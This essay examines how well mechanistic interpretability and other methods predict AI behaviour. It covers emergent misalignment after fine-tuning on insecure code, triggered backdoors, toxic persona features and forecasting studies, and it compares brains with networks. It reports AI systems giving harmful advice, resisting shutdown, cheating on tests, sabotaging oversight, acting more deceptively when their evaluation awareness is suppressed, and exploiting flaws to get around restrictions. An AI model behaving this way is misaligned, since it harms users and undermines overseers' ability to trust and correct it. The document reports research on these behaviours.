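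Because of this low score, Betley and colleagues asked the model about subjects unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly harmful answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. They called this effect, in which training on a narrow fault leads to harmful conduct in unrelated areas, emergent misalignment.

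Several comparisons narrowed down the cause. Jailbroken models, which the team had fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code, so the effect is more than a loss of safety training. A model trained on code with the same kinds of flaw was not misaligned when the requests in its training data explained that the code was for teaching. In another version, the training answers were insecure only if the request contained a certain trigger. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the resulting models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise.

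Before publishing, the team described the experiments to AI safety researchers and asked what results they expected. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, said the researchers had not expected what happened. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes him in reply to people on Twitter who called the finding obvious after reading it. The survey is useful evidence because it recorded the researchers' expectations before they knew the results.

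The effect does not occur in every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it less often than GPT-4o, and the small GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk some months later, Evans reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 and said that it also appears in base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that all four model families tested had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code.

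By contrast, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open-source models. Larger models tended to be more affected (a correlation of 0.67). The models mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A developer can use this pattern to decide when to stop training without knowing what happens inside the model.

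### Why the training rule left the result open

Gradient descent makes whatever changes lower the loss on the training examples. Fine-tuning on insecure code could teach a model to write bad code when someone asks for code, or it could make the model more malicious in general. Both changes lower the loss, and the examples include no questions on other subjects, such as marriage or world government, where malicious answers would raise it.

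A toy model with two weights shows what decides between them. Suppose that the model's tendency to do harm is

on coding requests: n + k × s

on all other requests: k × s

The weight *n* affects only code, while *s* controls a general disposition to do harm. The number *k*, which fine-tuning leaves alone, is how strongly that disposition influences the output. Both weights start at zero, and training raises the score on coding requests to 1. The loss is *k* times as sensitive to *s* as to *n*, so each step changes *s* by *k* times as much. By the time the coding score reaches 1, the score on all other requests is

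k² / (1 + k²)

If *k* is 1/3, this is 0.1, and the model has learned a mostly narrow fault. If *k* is 3, it is 0.9, and nearly all of the change carries over to requests that were not in the training data. The training rule and the examples are the same in both cases. Only *k* differs, and the model's earlier training set its value, so forecasting the result requires knowing something about the learned mechanism.

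### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for a general disposition of this kind inside GPT-4o. They first extended the experiment to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Whatever the subject, fine-tuning on incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

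The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activity as many features, much as the transcoder in Anthropic's circuit tracing does. The search had three steps.

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had risen.
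2. They took 1,000 features with large increases and added each one artificially to the original model's activity, which is called steering. They kept the ten that did most to make its answers harmful, and checked that subtracting these features from the misaligned models made their answers less harmful.
3. They read the texts that activated these ten features most strongly.

The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

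This suggests an explanation for the surprising result. A model trained on a huge amount of human writing can imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to supply flawed code, so strengthening the features for malicious characters lowers the loss on the new examples. These characters also do harm in other ways, so the model starts to imitate that behaviour too. In the toy model, such a character is a disposition with a large *k*.

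Later work supports most of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. The team searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits appear early in a model's original training and still steer it after all later stages. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by importance in several misaligned models and found that three of the top five positions were the same in every model.

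The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity had fallen most. Restoring some of these was enough to realign the misaligned models, but many of the most effective ones did little to misalign the original model when suppressed. Researchers who looked only at the features that had grown stronger would have missed this part of the change.

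### What the features predicted

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on different subjects and found that the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had chosen the feature by looking at nine of those misaligned models. But they report that a single misaligned model would have been enough to rank the most relevant features at the top.

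In a better test, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect answers. The models gave misaligned answers to the 44 main test questions once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5%, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment on those questions. The team separately trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It also scored 0% on the main questions, but the feature was more active than before the training. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

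These are among the clearest published signs that internal evidence can reveal a problem a standard test has missed. But it is debatable whether the feature correctly predicted behaviour at 5%. Those models gave no misaligned answers in the test, so the signal may have indicated what more bad data would do rather than anything the existing models would do.

The standard questions may also have been too narrow. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of good conduct and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on the result. The models seemed aligned in the standard evaluation at every mixture. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set a coding context, the models gave misaligned answers, and gave more of them as the share of insecure code rose. The early signal in OpenAI's models might have reflected hidden misalignment of this kind. Giving the 5% models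 a coding prompt would test this through behaviour alone, without using features.

The features also helped a little to predict what form the misalignment would take. Obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than subtly wrong advice did, and models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers. Wang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

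### Forecasting from the training data

A persona vector is a simpler way to represent a trait. *Where is the Mind?* describes how researchers compute one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) credits a 2025 study, by Runjin Chen and colleagues, with using the method to predict and control the shifts in character that narrow fine-tuning causes. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it. They average the model's internal activity in each condition and subtract:

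persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, which average (5, 1) when the model shows the trait and (1, 3) when it doesn't. The vector is the difference, (4, −2). If fine-tuning shifts the model's average activity by (2, −1), the shift points in the same direction as the vector, and the trait should become stronger. A shift of (1, 2) is at right angles to the vector (4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0), so the trait should stay about the same. Fine-tuning that only adds a fixed amount of the vector to the model's activity is mathematically the same as steering.

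The method does not work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure fails to extract some directions, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model can recover a missing direction.

To forecast how training will change a model, researchers have to start from the untouched model and the new data, because measuring the shift in a fine-tuned model only describes a change that has already happened. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran the training examples through the original model, averaged the resulting activity, and added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions. People and language models had removed anything from their hardest data that seemed related to the bias it would teach, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found anything suspicious in what was left. The table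 gives results for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on questions about its favourite animal, place or leader.

| Answer | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too low, and the one for New York was badly wrong. The real accuracy may be lower, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. A forecaster would have to choose the strength before knowing the outcome.

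They also tried the method on secure and insecure code. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 45.4% after training on insecure code and to 47.85% after training on secure code. The forecasts were 44.85% and 45.05%, respectively. These are good estimates, but secure code raised the rate slightly more than insecure code in this model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can predict emergent misalignment.

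Internal features can also help people inspect preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used statistical tests to find the features that differ most between the better and worse answers. They treated these differences as hypotheses about what a model will learn from the data, including things its developers did not intend. With this method they found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, makes a model easier to jailbreak.

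A forecaster can also read the fine-tuning data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions of the form "will fine-tuning this model on this dataset significantly increase this kind of misconduct?" The test models were more capable than any that the forecasting system had learned from, and the datasets were also new to it. Leading language models did poorly when asked directly for a probability, with AUC-ROC scores between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Models that forecast their own changes scored 0.448.

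The team's own system scored 0.801. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it pushes towards the misconduct in question and how broadly it pushes towards misconduct of any kind. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often that misconduct increased in earlier cases and how often the model being trained already showed it. The misconduct increased in about 22% of the test cases. Always predicting a probability of 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the system.

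This system forecasts a model's behaviour without examining the model's internals. Yet the rating that influences its forecasts by far the most, breadth, came from the finding that emergent misalignment depends more on a general persona than on the subject of the training data. Research on mechanisms can therefore improve forecasts that use only text and past results. However, the system's successes come from multiple-choice tests. When the team used its ratings to remove harmful training examples, it was unclear whether the resulting models behaved better in open conversation.

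All these forecasts are statistical predictions of how often a model will show a trait. Betley's GPT-4o gave clearly harmful answers to selected questions about a fifth of the time, and Evans says the same model sometimes responds nicely and sometimes maliciously. A researcher who sees the toxic persona feature rise can expect more harmful answers, but can't predict which user will get one or whether the model will recommend fraud or antifreeze.

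### Simple methods and partial knowledge

A forecast from internal evidence is useful only if it improves on methods that take less work, and it often doesn't. Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113 and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that his team had compared ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's activity. Simple probes, which need little enough computation to run on every request, did better than sparse autoencoders.

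Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without studying its internal activity. Another group had reported that models resisted being shut down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. One of Nanda's colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish a set of maths problems. When he added an instruction that allowing a shutdown mattered more than the problems, the resistance disappeared. He had explained the behaviour and correctly predicted the effect of an intervention by reading and rewriting text.

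Nanda also warned that a successful intervention can support the wrong explanation. Researchers had altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even gave directions to Rome for a visit. The alteration had overridden the old fact with a very strong signal, although these answers made it look as if one stored fact had replaced another. The signal also affected other answers, which a real replacement would not have done. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model could answer "Rome".

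Sparse autoencoders do better when nobody knows what to look for. Nanda cites a competition at Anthropic to discover a model's secret objective, which the teams with sparse autoencoders won. But planted faults may be a poor guide to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained the same hidden behaviour into models in several ways and found that the training method and the way the data was generated strongly affected how easily the tools revealed it.

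The strongest results on ordinary use come from a method that does not use mechanisms. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed everything after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the frequency of each kind of misconduct in these replies as their forecast. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use.

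The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases and 20 kinds of misconduct. The method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes. For GPT-5.4, however, it was on average no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Its worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which it predicted at a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough, especially the tools available to the model.

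Results like these have changed what some researchers hope for. Nanda told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability, a full and reliable account of what a model is thinking, is probably unachievable. Models are too complicated and messy, and even if researchers understood 90% of one, the remaining 10% could contain deception. He still thinks partial understanding is valuable for testing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents. He notes that no other method offers guarantees either, so he favours combining several imperfect safeguards. This is a reasonable response to the evidence, but it gives up on forecasting that a particular model will never deceive its users, which many people had wanted from the field.

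### Internal evidence in assessments of current models

AI companies now use internal evidence when they assess new models. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report that accompanies a release), Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. If so, the model does not take them because it fails to register that they are wrong, and teaching it to recognise them might not help. But the analyses explained conduct that Anthropic had already observed.

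Internal evidence is more informative about whether a model behaves differently during a test. If it does, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. According to kingjinsight, a commentator on the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found the model's internal representation of being under evaluation and suppressed it, and the model then behaved more deceptively. The intervention may have revealed deception that ordinary tests had understated. It may also have put the model in an artificial state that caused some of the extra deception. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the rate of deception under suppression with the rate in real use.

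Events later in 2026 strengthened the sceptics' case. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Anthropic was already using interpretability when it rated the risk as "very low", and it revised that rating in response to its models' behaviour.

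Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they did little harm.

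Behavioural tests had not prevented the incidents either, so this does not show that internal evidence is useless. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* names two weaknesses that affect both approaches. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and some misalignment may appear only in contexts that are hard to find. Features and probes could help with the first, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 does not always verbalise its awareness of a test. They help less with the second if researchers measure them only on prompts without the relevant context.

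Outside readers disagree about how much confidence the assessments deserve. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model does not write down, and many evaluators are models from the same family, which may share its blind spots. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that a newer model's misalignment risk is low, but he thinks the company still bases its risk ratings on "vibes" once it has gathered the data.

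## Where the comparison between brains and networks holds and where it breaks

The argument from the brain works only if networks resemble brains in the ways that matter for prediction. Both contain several kinds of mechanism, so it is easy to compare a mechanism in one with the wrong mechanism in the other.

### Which mechanisms correspond

Synaptic plasticity corresponds loosely to gradient descent, in that both change connections through experience. Hebb's rule adjusts a synapse using only the activity of the two neurons it joins, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight according to an error measured at the network's output. Neuroscientists still debate whether brains have an equivalent of that error. A brain also keeps learning for life, while companies normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A conversation changes a person's synapses but not a released model's weights,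 although its text influences the model's replies until the conversation ends. In this respect, a model's behaviour is easier to predict from one week to the next than a person's.

The adult brain's language network corresponds to a circuit in a language model, since both are learned machinery that produces behaviour. Researchers understand the circuit better. They can locate the brain's language network and describe what patients lose without it. For the circuit that makes a model predict "Mary" rather than "John", they can also list the steps that its 26 attention heads carry out. The units that Badr AlKhamissi's team located in language models are a closer match to the brain's language network, because researchers know where they are and roughly what a model loses without them, but not what they compute.

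Recovery after a stroke corresponds to retraining a damaged network. If an engineer deletes part of a network and trains the rest on more examples, the remaining weights change and performance can improve. Similarly, a patient's surviving synapses change over months of using language. Both kinds of recovery need new experience and depend on what survived.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit none of these pairs, because they take over from the name movers within a single run, without any learning. If researchers switch the name movers back on, the next run shows no trace of the damage. Calling this plasticity confuses learning with the way a trained system responds to unusual input.

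*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a better counterpart in mice, an experiment on a motor area that is active in both halves of the brain while the animal waits to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The intact side had apparently restored the other within a single trial, which leaves little time for learning. The match is imperfect, because the silenced area came back into use, whereas an ablated head stays off for the whole run.

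Compensation makes damage hard to interpret in both brains and networks. Silencing a certain song area in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its singing. Permanently destroying the area also disrupts singing, but the bird recovers. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much the bird needs the area. Ablating an attention head in a language model can instead understate the head's importance, because other heads make up for the loss.

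### Principles for inferring a mechanism

Hu and colleagues think the two fields keep running into the same problems, and they propose principles for avoiding them. One principle, which applies to every experiment, is that results depend on how researchers measure. For example, when researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another, the result can depend on how they altered the original input and which score they use. The other principles concern five questions about a proposed mechanism.

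1. Is the researcher studying the right kind of thing? In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read information about an animal's task from a whole population of neurons after they had excluded the individual neurons that responded selectively to it.
2. Does the system use the information? Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.
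3. What does the part do? An ablation can show that a part matters and still fit several accounts of its job. A researcher should predict what else would change, and what would not, if her account were right.
4. How do the parts depend on one another? Silencing one side of the mouse's brain and then both sides answered this for the motor area.
5. What stays the same when the task, the training or the size of the system changes?

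Hu and colleagues do not test whether following these recommendations leads to better explanations, but the failures described earlier fit them well. For example, the published account of the name circuit failed on new sentences because it left out some connections between heads, the subject of the fourth question.

Hu and colleagues also warn that a mechanism found in a model is at most a hypothesis about anything outside the model. For example, researchers who find a circuit that picks names in GPT-2 still have to test people to learn whether they pick names the same way. Likewise, neuroscientists' failure to predict what people say is a reason to doubt that studying circuits will let researchers predict what chatbots say, but only experiments on chatbots can settle the question.

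### The six cases side by side

The table roughly rates how well knowledge of each system's mechanisms, or brain data used as a proxy for that knowledge, has supported each kind of prediction. It leaves out anything people can learn just by running a network.

| Case | Capacity | Intervention | Statistical | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, crab and fly circuits | Good in normal conditions | Good for some circuits | Fair | None for behaviour |
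| Language in the brain | Good | Good after a stroke at birth | Fair | None |
| Human choices and traits | Little | Fair, from lesions and treatments | Weak | Slightly better than guessing |
| Addition network | Good | Good | Good | Every answer |
| Language model circuits | Good for repeated patterns | Fair, because of compensation | Fair | Whether some answers are right |
| Conduct after fine-tuning | Little | Good for steering | Mixed | None |

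The ratings depend more on how narrow the system's task is than on whether it is a brain or a network. Researchers can work out individual outputs from the mechanism only for the addition network, which performs a single task. Circuits in language models support about the same kinds of prediction as a fly's feeding circuit. Nobody can predict a sentence from a brain scan or from a persona feature. The comparison between brains and networks therefore holds fairly well for predictions from mechanisms, and the differences mostly concern other ways of predicting.

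### Running a copy

Researchers have much better access to artificial networks than to brains. They can record every unit, change any weight, restore the original exactly and try again. When a worm's neurons responded differently to the same stimulation on different occasions, researchers could not return the worm to its earlier state to find out why.

Researchers can also predict a network's reply by running a copy of it, which will normally give the same reply if it has the same input and the same random numbers. This is an outcome prediction, the hardest of the four kinds, but it requires no understanding of the model. Nobody can do the same with a person. Even identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, have different memories.

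Sampling limits this method. Suppose that the forecaster doesn't have the random numbers, and that the copy picks the same token as the original 98% of the time at each step. The chance that the two agree on all of a 200-token reply is

0.98^200 ≈ 0.018

or less than 2%. Telling both programs always to choose the likeliest token removes the randomness but not every difference. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the last digit. In the most common format for precise arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference of this size can change which one wins, and every later token depends on that choice.

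A forecaster without the random numbers can still run the copy many times and count. If a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs at a rate of one in 1,000, and about 300,000 runs if the rate is one in 100,000. A model that answers millions of messages a day will therefore sometimes do things that its makers never saw in testing.

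Changing inputs are a bigger problem. To run the copy, the forecaster has to know what inputs the original will receive. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. A web agent reads pages that other people write and change, and its early actions affect what it sees later. Such differences caused most of the large errors in OpenAI's simulation of real use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. People who use a commercial model through a website don't have its weights, so only the company can make an exact copy.

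Even a perfect copy shows only what will happen with the input it receives. To predict what a model will do with untried inputs, a forecaster needs a pattern that still holds for them. The Transmitter describes a view in machine learning and statistics that mechanisms are the relations that still support prediction after accidental correlations have gone. It also reports that full access does not guarantee finding them. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely grows exponentially with the number of parts. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, sets of heads that researchers could remove. Real circuits are often much easier to understand than the worst case, and researchers found the name circuit with far fewer experiments. Still, an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part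 of a network, and they can sometimes change a behaviour by editing weights outside the part they had identified as responsible.

### Shared layout and convergence

Human brains develop from nearly the same genes into nearly the same layout, so what a neurologist learns from one group of patients usually applies to the next. A commenter in an online forum, who had studied the brain for years, argued that brains are easier to interpret than networks for two reasons. First, brains are modular. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, does a specific job and sits in the same place in everyone, and even in other species. Second, brains can rewire only to a limited extent. The commenter compared a neuron to a house in San Diego with a cable that runs to one neighbourhood of New York. Learning can move the end of the cable by a few buildings, but not to another city. Someone with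 electrodes in her brain could not hide her fear from a scientist by moving it to a different region, even with practice. In a network, by contrast, training can put a function almost anywhere, and retraining may put it somewhere else.

Another commenter replied that a network's wiring is fixed too. Training can produce an enormous variety of functions by changing only the strengths of connections, so fixed wiring in the cortex does not imply fixed functions. The evidence from brain damage and blindness supports part of each position. After a stroke around birth, language moved to the other side of the brain, much further than the house analogy suggests, but it settled in the areas that mirror its usual ones. The visual cortex of people born blind responds to grammar, which would not happen if the brain were strictly modular. Below the level of regions, even a crab's well-mapped stomach circuit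 has different settings in every animal.

Separately trained networks also resemble one another more than the modularity argument allows. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, although the components that carried them out changed. They report a similar pattern for sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts. Individual features may differ from one autoencoder to the next, but the sets of directions they cover together are reproducible, much as two grids drawn at different angles can cover the same field.

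Nanda's five addition networks fit this description, since they shared a method but used different frequencies. The toxic persona also has counterparts in other models. But most of the deeper networks that added modulo 59 did not use circles, and emergent misalignment does not appear in every model.

The location of a function carries over from one person to another, so a surgeon knows roughly where to look for language before meeting the patient. Between networks, the algorithm is more likely to carry over than its location, so a researcher can expect a new language model to contain induction heads but has to search for them. Models from different companies converge, perhaps because they have similar architectures and learn from much of the same text, but a company can change either for its next model. Overall, shared design gives the understanding of people an advantage, though a smaller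 one than the forum commenter thought.

### Beliefs, desires and the limits of resemblance

People's similarity to one another helps them predict each other's behaviour without any neuroscience. Someone who wants to know how a friend will take bad news can imagine receiving it herself. She uses her own mind as a rough copy of his, which works because they have similar senses, needs and fears. It works less well if his life has been very different from hers.

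A user can also try to predict what a chatbot will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. By Dennett's standard, this is legitimate if the predictions are reliable. Language models learn from human writing, and a user who treats a chatbot as a polite assistant that wants to answer her question will be roughly right most of the time. The approach also worked in a harder case, when one of Nanda's colleagues found out why models were resisting shutdown.

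Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, two philosophers who have written on explaining AI decisions, describe systems for which this approach fails. Suppose that a network recognises pictures of dogs, and that its decisions depend heavily on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ / x₂³

where each x is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula, so nobody can use such a belief to predict the network's mistakes. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Explaining a decision by reasons assumes that whoever made it has recognisable concerns and beliefs. The paper argues that black-box models do not meet this condition, and that causal explanations suit them better.

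This is convincing for a program that sorts pictures, but less clearly so for a chatbot, because some of a chatbot's features do correspond to recognisable characters. However, those characters can change in ways that people do not, as GPT-4o's did after fine-tuning on insecure code. Treating a model as a person works best on ordinary requests, where plenty of experience confirms it, and is least reliable after unusual training or in unusual situations, where a forecast would be most useful.

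### Track records, replacement and copies

Institutions also predict people's behaviour from records. An insurer who knows how many drivers crashed last year can set this year's premiums, because drivers change slowly. Courts and licensing boards rely on longer experience of how people act under oath, under pressure or with other people's money.

AI companies replace their models within months, as Anthropic's releases in 2026 show. A model's record still helps predict how its successor will behave, and for GPT-5.4 the previous model's record was on average as good a predictor as OpenAI's simulation. But an insurer would be uneasy if all the drivers in the country were replaced twice a year, even if the new drivers were usually similar to the old ones. A company could keep one version in service for decades, giving it a longer record than any human employee's, but the company would miss the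 improvements in later versions.

Copying has a different effect on risk, because copies share the same faults. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of scan. About ten will misread it, and almost certainly fewer than 30. Now suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that training left it with a fault that makes it misread such scans. The expected number of hospitals with wrong readings is again ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. Second opinions from copies also lose their value. If three doctors are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time, whereas three copies that make the same mistakes will still be wrong 5% of the time.

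People's errors are not fully independent either, since doctors learn from the same textbooks. Copying a network is a serious danger when nobody finds a fault early, because every copy has it. Copying is an advantage when someone does find the fault early, because the company can then correct every copy, while retraining 1,000 doctors takes years.

### The case against a double standard

People often answer worries about opaque AI by pointing out that humans are opaque too. If a bank may let a loan officer follow a hunch, it seems inconsistent to forbid it to use a neural network because nobody can interpret the weights. The best-known version of this argument is in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019), which points out that appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and that an applicant's clothes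 may influence a loan officer. Judges and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but those may not be the reasons that influenced them.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses an experiment on choice blindness that shows how far people's explanations of their choices can be from the actual causes. Participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Claude failed in a similar way when it said it had done a sum by the method taught in school, though it had used a different method.

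Zerilli and colleagues conclude that AI decision tools should give the kind of reasons people give. For example, an insurance program might tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done at most a tenth of her driving at night. She can use this explanation, whereas a printout of the program's weights would not help her. They think decisions with higher stakes should require more transparency, whether a person or a machine makes them. But they would accept stricter standards for AI if it became far more accurate and less biased than people.

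The argument is influential in medicine. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the view that clinicians should worry no more about an opaque AI than about a colleague's opaque advice. Most people do worry more about AI. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

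Training can create something very similar to temptation when it rewards a model for a high score that the model can also get by cheating. This weakens Zerilli and colleagues' argument that machines don't need the threat of punishment because nothing can tempt them to behave badly. Since they made that argument, OpenAI has had to measure how often its released models cheat.

### Objections and what they support

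Many explanations of AI decisions come from a second program. One such program, LIME, varies the input slightly, observes how the network's output changes and fits a simple formula to the results. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call the product a rationalisation, because the formula is accurate only for inputs close to the one being explained. For example, the line 2x − 1 closely matches the curve x² near x = 1. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.2 and the curve 1.21, but at x = 3 they give 5 and 9. An explanation that is accurate for one loan applicant can therefore be wrong for another.

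People's explanations may be rationalisations too, but Peters argues that they can influence the person's later behaviour, whereas the output of a program like LIME has no influence on the network it describes. Someone who gives a reason often commits herself to acting on it. If a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, she has a motive to apply the same rule to the next applicant, even if her real reason was his accent. Other people can then predict her better. A chatbot's stated reasons can affect its later replies in the same conversation, but they normally don't affect its conversations with other users. Peters claims only that such commitments sometimes make people more transparent, and a manager can still ignore her own rule.

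Günther and Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 for a double standard in explaining algorithms and human decisions, using the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people as an example. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and software responded by pushing the nose down. It is more useful to say that the design relied heavily on one sensor than that the software believed the plane was climbing and decided to correct this, because engineers can fix the design. They argue that people can inspect and change an algorithm's design much more easily than a brain, and are therefore more responsible for what the algorithm does.

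The point about responsibility is strong, but the example is a poor guide to neural networks. Engineers had designed the software's rules, so they could find the flaw in the design. With a language model, the fault may instead lie in the learned mechanism. Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest using explanations of the design when a network is too opaque for explanations by reasons, but nobody has a design explanation for most behaviour of large models.

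Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people. He objects that the hidden workings of people are stable, similar from one person to the next and fairly safe, while the hidden workings of AI systems are varied and change quickly. One of his examples is an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions in some strange way, though he admits that the people who fear this may be mistaken. His other example, which does not depend on their being right, is that people discriminate in familiar ways, but an AI may invent new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill would apply the same standard to people, so it is not a prejudice against machines. He says that if a new kind of human were as varied and fast-changing as AI, and possibly as indifferent to others, we should not trust such people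 with our decisions either.

The convergence between networks suggests that AI is less varied than Hill says, but the surprises after fine-tuning support what he says about stability. Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of this. If the demand for transparency rises with the stakes, it can also rise with uncertainty about how a system will behave, and a single rule would then require more transparency from a new AI than from an experienced judge. But they cannot conclude that the two deserve equal trust just because human reasoning is also opaque.

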